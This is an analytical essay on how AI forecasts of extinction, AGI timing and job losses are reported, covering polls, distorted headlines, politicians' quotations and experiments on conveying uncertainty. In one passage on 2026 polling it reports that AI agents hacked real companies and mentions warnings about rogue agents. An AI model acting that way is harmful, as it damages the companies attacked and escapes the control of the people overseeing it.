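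Roser excluded all opt-in polls, in which respondents sign themselves up for a panel, because such samples can give very inaccurate results. One opt-in poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, whereas Pew got 3% when it asked a randomly recruited panel the same question. YouGov's panel is also opt-in, so the longest polling series on extinction comes from a weaker type of sample. If the panel's bias stays about the same from year to year, the trend is more trustworthy than the level in any one year.

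One of Quinnipiac's questions allows a comparison between opinion before and after 8 September. In March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 53% in the September poll. Quinnipiac almost certainly did the September interviews after the posts, as it had released the March poll only a week after finishing the calls. This measure therefore didn't rise after the posts, despite their very large audience. It may be the wrong measure, since people can think AI is dangerous in the long run but useful in their daily lives.

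### Headlines about the polls

Some outlets distorted the *Politico* poll much as others had distorted the forecasts. The Express Tribune's headline accurately said that a majority "see risk", but Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) presented that judgement about risk as fear. Landymore (2026) went further in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, although the reported results did not measure terror. When YouGov (2026) asked Americans in the spring how they felt about advances in AI, 54% picked "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 23% "scared".

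Landymore also writes that Harris voters were "70 percent likely" to see at least a moderate risk, when the poll found that 70% of them did. This confuses a share with a probability, though the mistake is harmless here.

Roser changed the meaning more subtly when, after giving Quinnipiac's exact wording, he described the 73% as the share who "believe there is a risk" that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Most people who say they are concerned presumably do believe that, but some of the 14% who said they were "not so concerned" may believe it too.

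### Jobs, data centres, incidents and progress

In polls reported by Pew Research Center (2026), the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% by early August 2023. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since then, up to the latest poll in June 2026. If general unease about AI came mainly from a steady supply of alarming forecasts, it should have kept growing. The increase coincided with both ChatGPT reaching a mass audience and the first famous warnings about extinction, so either could have caused it.

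Worry about jobs is another possible explanation for the swing in concern about extinction. Pew found that 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll in which 56% of voters said AI hurts job creation and 63% said it hurts privacy. The evidence on people's worries about their own jobs is less clear. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 30% of employed people were concerned in March that AI would make their job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. But YouGov found that 35% of workers worried about losing their job or hours in July 2023 and 36% in April 2026, and the share barely changed in between. Concern about extinction fell by several points and recovered over the same period, so people's fear for their own jobs probably didn't cause the swing.

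Wilkins (2026), in *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out*, reports that negative feeling about AI and its data centres rose as Americans became more familiar with the technology. The two trends could coincide for reasons other than the one the headline suggests, which is that learning about AI puts people off it. Objecting to a nearby data centre could explain why someone wants less AI, but it is a poor explanation for thinking that AI might kill everyone.

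In the summer of 2026, AI agents hacked real companies, and Quinnipiac's September poll release begins with "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". Reports of the hacking and forecasts of extinction reached the public within weeks of each other, so no poll from that autumn can separate their effects on opinion. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% said humans using AI to do harm and 33% said autonomous agents. This is weak evidence against either the hacks or the extinction forecasts being the main source of unease.

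People may also have noticed for themselves how fast AI was improving. In March 2026, a slight majority of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Older evidence suggests that the public doesn't need newspapers to arrive at a short timeline. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, the median American expected human-level AI in five years. The researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed that October gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. The definitions differ, and a few well-known experts were already giving earlier dates. Still, *AI 2027* was not published until two years later, and a reader who trusted the largest expert surveys would have expected a later date than most Americans did. Watching films or using ChatGPT seem likelier sources of the public's short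 timelines. Headlines about short timelines may therefore have confirmed what many people already assumed.

Opinion differs outside the United States. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries, as Chalfant (2026) reports in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*. The forecasts are available in all these countries, though local newspapers may cover them less.

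### Agreeing with Amodei

In April 2026 the pollster Opinium asked 2,000 British adults whether they agreed with Amodei's forecast about jobs. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that 56% did. The release describes the forecast accurately, keeping the words "could", "entry-level" and "white-collar".

Respondents who agreed with Amodei's claim found it plausible when it was presented to them, but their agreement doesn't show that they had heard it before, that they believed it because he made it, or that they would have said "half" or "five years" if asked for their own forecast. In the same survey, 57% thought AI would eliminate far more jobs than it creates. This is so close to the share who agreed with Amodei's claim that many respondents may have agreed because they were already gloomy about AI and jobs.

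But only 25% of them accepted the World Economic Forum's prediction that, by 2030, AI will have created two jobs for every one it displaces. The gap was smaller among employers, with 59% agreeing with Amodei and 47% with the Forum. Those shares add up to 106%, so at least 6% of employers must have agreed with both forecasts, even though they point in nearly opposite directions.

Bobby Duffy, who directs the Policy Institute at King's, called the public's fear "perhaps no surprise" when figures such as Amodei make predictions like this one. He may be right, but the survey can't test that explanation. Researchers could test it by asking all respondents whether they had already heard the forecast, then showing it to half of them without Amodei's name. Duffy also noted that Amodei had since painted a more optimistic picture of the job market. Respondents were therefore endorsing a forecast that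 Amodei had partly backed away from, and a newspaper report that "most Britons agree with Amodei" would be out of date.

In the survey, 55% of workers weren't worried about AI replacing their own job. A plumber or a senior accountant could expect half of entry-level jobs to disappear and still feel safe, without contradicting themselves.

### Believing in extinction without ranking it

Salience is how high an issue ranks among a person's concerns, and it can be low even for an issue that people think could kill them. In The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of those polled thought extinction was likely but did not name AI.

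These figures allow a rough calculation that Jain doesn't make. If 27% of voters think extinction likely and 25% think so without ranking AI as a leading issue, then 2% do both, which is about 7% of those who expect extinction. The other 4% who rank AI as a leading issue are about 5% of the remaining 73% of voters. The figures are rounded, so the two rates could easily be equal. Expecting AI to end humanity seems to have made almost no difference to whether a voter treated it as a leading issue.

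The headline's "don't care" overstates the point, since people can care about an issue and still rank it third behind the cost of living and health care. The question was about what was likely, so "could" is too weak.

Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives, and that opinion could then move very quickly. He compares it with abortion, where polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once it happened. Another explanation is that people can call something "likely" in a poll without having to act on it. Both explanations fit the experiments in which a pessimistic message changed what people said about politics but very few of them signed a petition.

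### Support for a pause

*Politico*'s poll was widely reported as showing that about half of Americans want to pause AI. In the poll, 48% chose a statement that AI is already "good enough" and that development should be paused to reduce risks, while 31% chose one that development should continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. People who wanted development to slow down but continue had no obvious answer to choose.

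Support for stopping looked quite different when Quinnipiac offered four options. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred slowing down. CBS News put "slow development but not stop it" in its headline. "Half of Americans want a pause" and "Most Americans don't want to stop AI" are therefore both defensible summaries of opinion in the same month, and campaigners on either side can cite the one that suits them.

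In its second poll of April 2023, YouGov tested the effect of wording on support for a proposed six-month pause. It randomly gave people a bare question, one that mentioned technology leaders' fears of "profound risks", or one that also included the critics' reply. Support was 57%, 61% and 60% respectively. With only about 330 people in each group, chance could explain these differences. Support under the second wording differed more between the two April polls, falling from 69% in the first, taken just after the open letter that proposed the pause, to 61% in the second. The effect of the publicity may have been fading, but the question order and type of sample had also changed.

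Support for milder policies was high well before the September warnings. In YouGov's poll that spring, 75% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that majorities across the political spectrum thought the government had done too little. Politicians who wanted to regulate AI therefore had most of the public with them before Hubinger posted his number. By late September, 86% backed independent safety standards even if they slowed development. *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that 81% put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of innovation.

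### What politicians did with the forecasts

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, handled an expert warning about AI carefully in a speech in October 2023. He quoted the one-sentence statement on extinction word for word and attributed it to the experts who had signed it. He added that some experts think AI will never cause extinction and that people needn't lose sleep over the risk. He also didn't add a probability to the statement, which contained none.

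In 2015 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Richard Blumenthal quoted this accurately to Altman at a US Senate hearing in May 2023, but then suggested that Altman may have had in mind the effect on jobs, although the statement was about human extinction. This is one of the clearest cases of a politician playing down a forecast. He seems to have done it by accident, because the effect on jobs was what frightened him.

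When Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill in November 2025 to make companies report layoffs caused by AI, Hawley said that experts project AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. The numbers match Amodei's forecast, and Hawley kept the word "could", but he attributed to experts a forecast made by one chief executive. Many economists would not have endorsed Amodei's figures.

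After the warnings of September 2026, Senator Chris Van Hollen called on the government to "pump the brakes" until it had rules, including mandatory safeguards and testing, to stop AI from doing "grave harm". Common Dreams ran his statement in its story about the *Politico* poll. He didn't quote Hubinger's forecast in those remarks. Warning of "grave harm" is a much weaker claim than warning of extinction, so a senator who thought Hubinger's estimate far too high could have made the same demand.

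Trump, by contrast, dismissed the warnings and continued to treat AI as an economic and technological priority. But The Express Tribune reported that 60% of his voters in the poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, and 44% wanted to pause its development.

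## What forecasters, press officers and journalists can do

Nobody seems to have tested how to report forecasts about AI to the public without distorting them. Researchers have tested this with health news, climate reports and official statistics, and the results mostly favour giving a probability as a number, with its limits in the same sentence. Some critics object that experts shouldn't publish a numerical probability of human extinction at all.

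### A trial with 312 press releases

The observational studies of health news couldn't show whether more careful press releases would lead to more careful news, so the Cardiff group tested this in a randomised trial, *Claims of causality in health news*, with nine UK press offices at journals, universities and research funders. The offices sent in 312 health-related releases just before publication, and the researchers chose at random which changes to suggest.

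One suggestion was to match the headline and main claims to the evidence. The claim "drinking wine increases cancer risk" could stay if it came from an experiment, but became "drinking wine may increase cancer risk" if the study had found only a correlation. The other suggestion was to add a statement about cause. For correlational research, this was a caveat, for example that the study was observational and so couldn't show that wine had caused the cancers.

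The researchers assigned 64 releases to the first suggestion, 79 to the second, 80 to both and 89 to neither. They proposed an irrelevant synonym for the last group, such as "drink" for "beverage". Press offices could accept, edit or reject any suggestion, and many drafts needed no change.

| What happened to the releases | Match claims to evidence | Add a statement about cause |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the suggestion | 144 | 159 |
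| Already did it | 55 | 48 |
| Made no causal claim to change | 30 | Not relevant |
| Press office accepted | 35 | 66 |
| Press office refused | 24 | 45 |

Only about a quarter of the releases assigned to the first suggestion changed because of it. Press officers accepted about three in five suggestions of each kind, but they accepted only 9 of the 22 that would have changed a headline.

The randomised groups therefore ended up with similar releases. Among observational studies, 76% of release headlines were suitably cautious in the groups that got the first suggestion, compared with 70% in the others. This small difference probably explains why the share of news headlines that matched the evidence rose by only four percentage points. Almost all of that rise came from the group assigned both suggestions, where 62% of news headlines matched, compared with 49% to 52% in the other three groups.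 The main claims in the news text hardly changed.

The researchers also compared releases by what they actually contained. News headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time when the release did and 32% when it didn't. A statement about cause appeared in 20% of news stories when the release included one, and in under 1% otherwise. This comparison wasn't randomized, so these larger differences could partly reflect the kinds of study that careful press officers handle.

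We can check the figure for statements about cause against the randomised result. About 40% of the releases assigned to that suggestion ended up with a statement, compared with 17% of the others. If a statement in the release puts one into a fifth of the stories, that 23-point gap should produce a gap of four to five points in the news. The gap in the trial was five points (15% against 10%), which is about the right size but too small to rule out chance.

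Even on the favourable reading, four in five news stories left out the statement. If a forecaster puts the condition "if someone builds superintelligence" in a separate sentence, many reporters will probably drop it.

### Caveats and coverage

The trial gave press officers little reason to fear that caution would reduce coverage. About 55% of releases made the news whether or not the researchers had suggested matching the claims to the evidence. For statements about cause, the figures were 53% with the suggestion and 56% without it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

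In their 2016 study, Sumner and colleagues combined their samples from journals and universities to look at caveats. Among releases that made claims about correlational research, 63% of those with a caveat got news coverage, compared with 47% of those without. Releases with a caveat about advice got less coverage than those without, 48% compared with 56%, but only 29 releases had one. Journalists passed on more of the caveats than in the later trial. When a release included a caveat about a causal claim, 46% of the news stories included one too, compared with 10% when it didn't.

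The trial's figure may be lower because it counted only explicit statements about whether the study could show cause and effect as caveats. Sumner and colleagues also warned that caveats might work partly because they are rare. Only about one release in seven had one, and journalists might start skipping them if every release had one.

Readers don't seem to mind caveats. Lewis Bott and colleagues tested this in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (2019). *Claims of causality in health news* reports that readers of stories with caveats rated the researchers as less confident but were just as interested. Conveying less confidence is appropriate when someone publishes a personal guess about AI.

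A caveat also has to be where people will read it. The press officers interviewed for *UK science press officers, professional vision and the generation of expectations* wanted releases to include caveats but did not necessarily care where they appeared. Journalists have repeatedly pointed out that few people finish an article. The same paper quotes Fiona Fox, who runs the UK's Science Media Centre, as telling a public inquiry into the press that quotation marks "should not be used to dress up overstatement". Her advice would have ruled out several headlines about Coxon and Hubinger.

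Publicity about exaggeration may reduce it without any formal intervention. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) compared press releases from the first halves of 2014 and 2015, before and after the Cardiff group's first paper drew wide attention. Among releases about correlational research whose journal articles had not overclaimed, the share that overclaimed fell from 28% to 13%. The releases came from the 20 universities covered in that first paper and the journal that published it, so their press officers were the most likely to have noticed the publicity.

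But only 98 releases qualified for the comparison, and the rate in 2011 had been about 19%, so 2014 may have been an unusually bad year for press releases. The rate in the news fell from 30% to 20%, which could be chance. Bratton and colleagues calculated that it should have fallen to about 22% if reporters kept copying releases as before, so the result is consistent with continued copying but doesn't confirm it. A regular count of distorted AI headlines would be inexpensive to try.

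### Putting a number on it

Forecasters often prefer words to numbers because numbers can sound falsely exact. But one reader may take "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50% and another at least 75%, according to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*. Official definitions differ too. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists "likely" as 60–90% for NATO, 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority and 66–100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

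For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois what probabilities the IPCC meant to convey in 13 sentences. The IPCC defines "very likely" as more than 90%, but a quarter of the volunteers thought it meant less than 70%. Budescu and colleagues call this an "illusion of communication", because people assume that everyone understands such words as they do.

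The results for low probabilities matter more for extinction forecasts. "Very unlikely" was supposed to mean less than 10%. When the sentences gave no numbers, the median reader took it to mean 33%. When a numerical range appeared beside the words, the median fell to 17%. One of the three sentences with this phrase had a double negative, which probably made it harder to interpret. But if the pattern holds for AI, a researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 5% and calls it "very unlikely" could leave people more worried than the number would.

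Across all the phrases, adding a numerical range reduced the share of readers' best estimates that fell outside the IPCC's definitions from 53% to 41%. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) found the same pattern in 24 countries, where readers pulled the probabilities towards 50% and numerical ranges brought them closer to what the IPCC meant. FERN reported in *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, a news story on the study, that 27% of people understood the phrases as intended without numbers and 40% did with them, so most people misread the phrases even when numbers were included.

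Where a forecast puts its numbers makes a big difference to how readers interpret its wording. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people statements from US intelligence reports. Some saw the official range in brackets after each phrase, such as "very unlikely (05–20%)". Others could click on a table of definitions or hover over the phrase to see the range, and a control group saw only the words. The ranges readers gave for the phrases overlapped with the official ones by 66% on average in the brackets group and 32% in the control group. The table and the hover text helped only a little. Wintle and colleagues note that in one of Budescu's surveys, readers clicked on the link to the definitions only one time in eight. A footnote or a linked supplement is probably no better than the table or the hover text.

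Experts may also worry that people will trust them less if they admit to being unsure. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text containing a statistic, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. For unemployment, one group saw only the estimate of 1,484,000. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third saw the estimate with a statement that it was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

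Trust in the number averaged 4.5 on a seven-point scale when no uncertainty was stated, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the vague sentence. The range didn't change trust in the people behind the report, but the vague sentence lowered it slightly. In a later experiment, adding the word "estimated" didn't affect trust, but only because readers didn't notice that it signalled uncertainty.

The comparison slightly favours numbers, since people who saw the range knew the estimate was good to within about 5%, while those who read the sentence could imagine a larger error. But in the second experiment, making the range half or twice as wide didn't change how uncertain readers thought the figure was. The team also tried a range, "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)", in a real BBC News article about unemployment. Readers noticed the uncertainty and trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as before.

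AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* concludes that giving the public numerical uncertainty is "fine". Van der Bles and colleagues tested only statistics about the present, and the conclusion is fair for those, but it has less support when applied to forecasts of extinction. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the top of the AI experts' confidence interval was twenty times the bottom, and readers who see a range that wide may well decide that nobody knows anything.

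Numerical forecasts can also mislead people. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) found in experiments that forecasts of a candidate's chance of winning made people more certain of the result, confused many of them and reduced turnout. Before the 2016 US election, forecasters gave Hillary Clinton a 70–99% chance of winning. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Probabilistic Forecasting Can Mislead Voters About Certainty of Election Outcomes*, many people took this to mean that she was guaranteed to win.

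Suppose a forecaster expects a candidate to get 52.5% of the vote in a two-way race, with a standard error of three points. The candidate's chance of winning is then about 80%. A reader who mistakes the 80% for a share of the vote will expect a landslide, and one who rounds it up to a certainty will also be wrong. Readers may round up "a 75% chance of AGI by 2035" in the same way, so the 25% chance that AGI won't arrive by then should appear beside it.

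### What the *AI 2027* authors changed

AI Futures Project tried to correct the record after newspapers distorted the forecast in *AI 2027*. Besides the paragraph in the introduction about the modal year, it made two changes in January 2026. It switched the default settings on its model's website from Lifland's to Kokotajlo's, because reporters had already been attributing the default dates to Kokotajlo. It also published a correction listing both men's past medians year by year, with links to the original statements where it had them, and separate columns for the mode, the median and the single run on median settings.

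The new default is the cleverest of these remedies because it works on people who don't read explanations. It doesn't stop anyone from confusing a single run of the model with a median, though. The public correction explains the difference, but it mainly reaches people who already follow the group's work.

No newspaper seems to have corrected its story. The correction names the articles it disputes but mentions no change to any of them, and the only reply the group reported was a denial. Forecasters probably have much more influence over a story before it is printed than after.

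One reader commented under the correction that forecasters should agree on standard words for probabilities. The experiments on climate and intelligence reports suggest that such words would help only if the numbers appeared next to them. The original *AI 2027* put the explanation in a footnote.

### Whether to publish p(doom)

In September 2026, Axios described p(doom) as an esoteric debate that had suddenly become a "gut-level question" for lawmakers, investors and ordinary people. Within days, several writers asked researchers to stop publishing p(doom) estimates. They objected that "more than 10%" would mislead people even when reported accurately, not that reporters had distorted it.

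Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, makes the most direct case against publishing personal probabilities of AI extinction. Gold, an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, argues that most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic will assume it's an expert estimate based on evidence. During the COVID pandemic, epidemiologists could study earlier outbreaks and well-understood biology, but nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold writes that "warning people does not require a made-up probability," though he accepts that private probabilities can help people compare and update their beliefs.

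Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that only the speaker's reputation supports it. She thinks averaging doesn't help, because the average of many baseless numbers is also baseless. She notes that answers in the 2022 forecasting tournament ranged from 0% to about 75% in nearly every group. She also quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that forecasters of AI extinction have no special knowledge or models that would make their hunches more credible than anyone else's.

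Willison (2026) quotes a broader complaint from the software engineer Bryan Cantrill. Cantrill argues that the public trusts experts because of their expertise, so experts should be most careful when they raise an alarm. Coxon mentioned attacks on infrastructure and biological weapons without explaining how either would kill everyone, and he isn't an expert on them. Cantrill wants an explanation of how this would happen, and wants biologists to assess it. His objection would apply even if nobody had mentioned a percentage.

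Evidence from elections supports the critics. *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) discusses a paper by Justin Grimmer, Dean Knox and Sean Westwood, who argue that presidential elections are too rare to show whether a forecaster is any good. The problem is much worse for forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be left to score them if it happened, and survival would do little to separate good forecasters from bad ones. Suppose one researcher gives a 10% chance of extinction within a decade and another gives 1%. They have then given survival a 90% and a 99% chance. The second figure is only 1.1 times the first, so ten years of survival would barely favour the second researcher.

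Defenders of numbers therefore can't promise that the outcome will show who was right about extinction. Their better argument is that words like "could" are worse, because they fit almost any probability and leave readers to supply a number. In the climate experiment, readers' numbers were far from what the authors meant. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that researchers agree in criticising probability words used without numbers.

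Vague words also hide disagreement. Hubinger's "more than 10%" and Williams's reported 70% would both become "a serious risk", and a reader wouldn't learn that two worried researchers differ by a factor of up to seven. Nobody can score an extinction forecast properly, but people can check whether it is consistent with the same person's other estimates, whether it has changed and whether a newspaper copied it correctly. Readers can catch Shendruk's slip about 2030, for instance, only because Hubinger gave a time limit.

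A warning without a number can also draw accusations of scaremongering. Coxon gave no probability, and Fortune (2026) quoted the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accusing him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". This example only partly supports giving a number, because Lorenz wanted proof of specific negligence rather than a percentage.

The critics are probably right that many people hear "10%" as a measurement, but the experiments don't support replacing it with words. Forecasters would do better to state the basis for the number alongside it, as in "my own guess is more than 10%, and I have no model behind it". That would answer much of Gold's complaint, though not Cantrill's. The case for numbers is also much stronger for dates than for extinction. Kokotajlo's mid-2028 median for automated coding can be checked fairly soon, and people can judge him on it and on similar forecasts.

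### Rewriting the invented forecast

The invented forecast at the start gave AGI an 18% chance of arriving in 2027, a 50% chance by the end of 2030 and a 75% chance by the end of 2035. Suppose a computer scientist made it in December 2026 without a formal model, and defined AGI as AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. Here are three versions of the forecast, each meant to be accurate even when quoted alone.

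**Headline:** "Researcher gives AGI a 50% chance by end of 2030"

A press release or news story about a forecast can give the probabilities, dates and method in its first sentence: "A computer scientist estimates, without a formal model, that AI has a 50% chance of matching people at nearly all mental work by the end of 2030, and a 25% chance of doing so only after 2035 or never."

A forecaster could post, "My personal estimate, as of December 2026, is a 50% chance of AGI (AI as good as people at nearly all mental work) by the end of 2030, and a 25% chance that it comes after 2035 or never."

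The headline is ten words long and keeps the speaker, the event, the probability and the date. It uses the median because 50% is hard to round up to a certainty, although some readers may take 50% to mean "no idea". The singular "researcher" should make it harder for the next writer to turn one person into "scientists".

The first sentence begins with the basis because people who shorten a sentence tend to cut the end. If someone stops at "2030", the remaining words are still true and still make clear that this is one person's estimate. The sentence also avoids the term AGI, which readers may define differently.

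The post is about 180 characters long, so it fits on any social network without a second post that people could leave out, as many did with Hubinger's caveat about present models. It includes the date because old forecasts stay online after the forecaster changes her mind.

It would be tempting to add "2027 is the likeliest single year, at 18%" to the post. Somebody would quote the first six words.

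No experiment has tested any of these choices on AI forecasts. Some are supported by evidence from other fields, and the rest are guesses based on errors in real headlines.

| Choice in the drafts | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Numbers instead of words such as "likely" | Extrapolated from experiments with climate and intelligence reports |
| A later date and "never" beside the median | Extrapolated from experiments with ranges around current statistics |
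| The basis inside the claim instead of in a later caveat | Extrapolated from health news, where most stories dropped a separate statement |
| A definition in place of "AGI", or beside it | Recommended by Budescu and colleagues for climate reports, on limited evidence |
| The median instead of the likeliest year | Untested |
| The basis first, and the date of the forecast | Untested |

A drawback of the drafts is that they leave out the early peak. A government that wants to know how soon it might have to deal with AGI needs the 18% chance for 2027 more than the median, and a reader who sees only "2030" may think there are four years to prepare. The full article should therefore give the 18% figure and the year 2027 in the same sentence.
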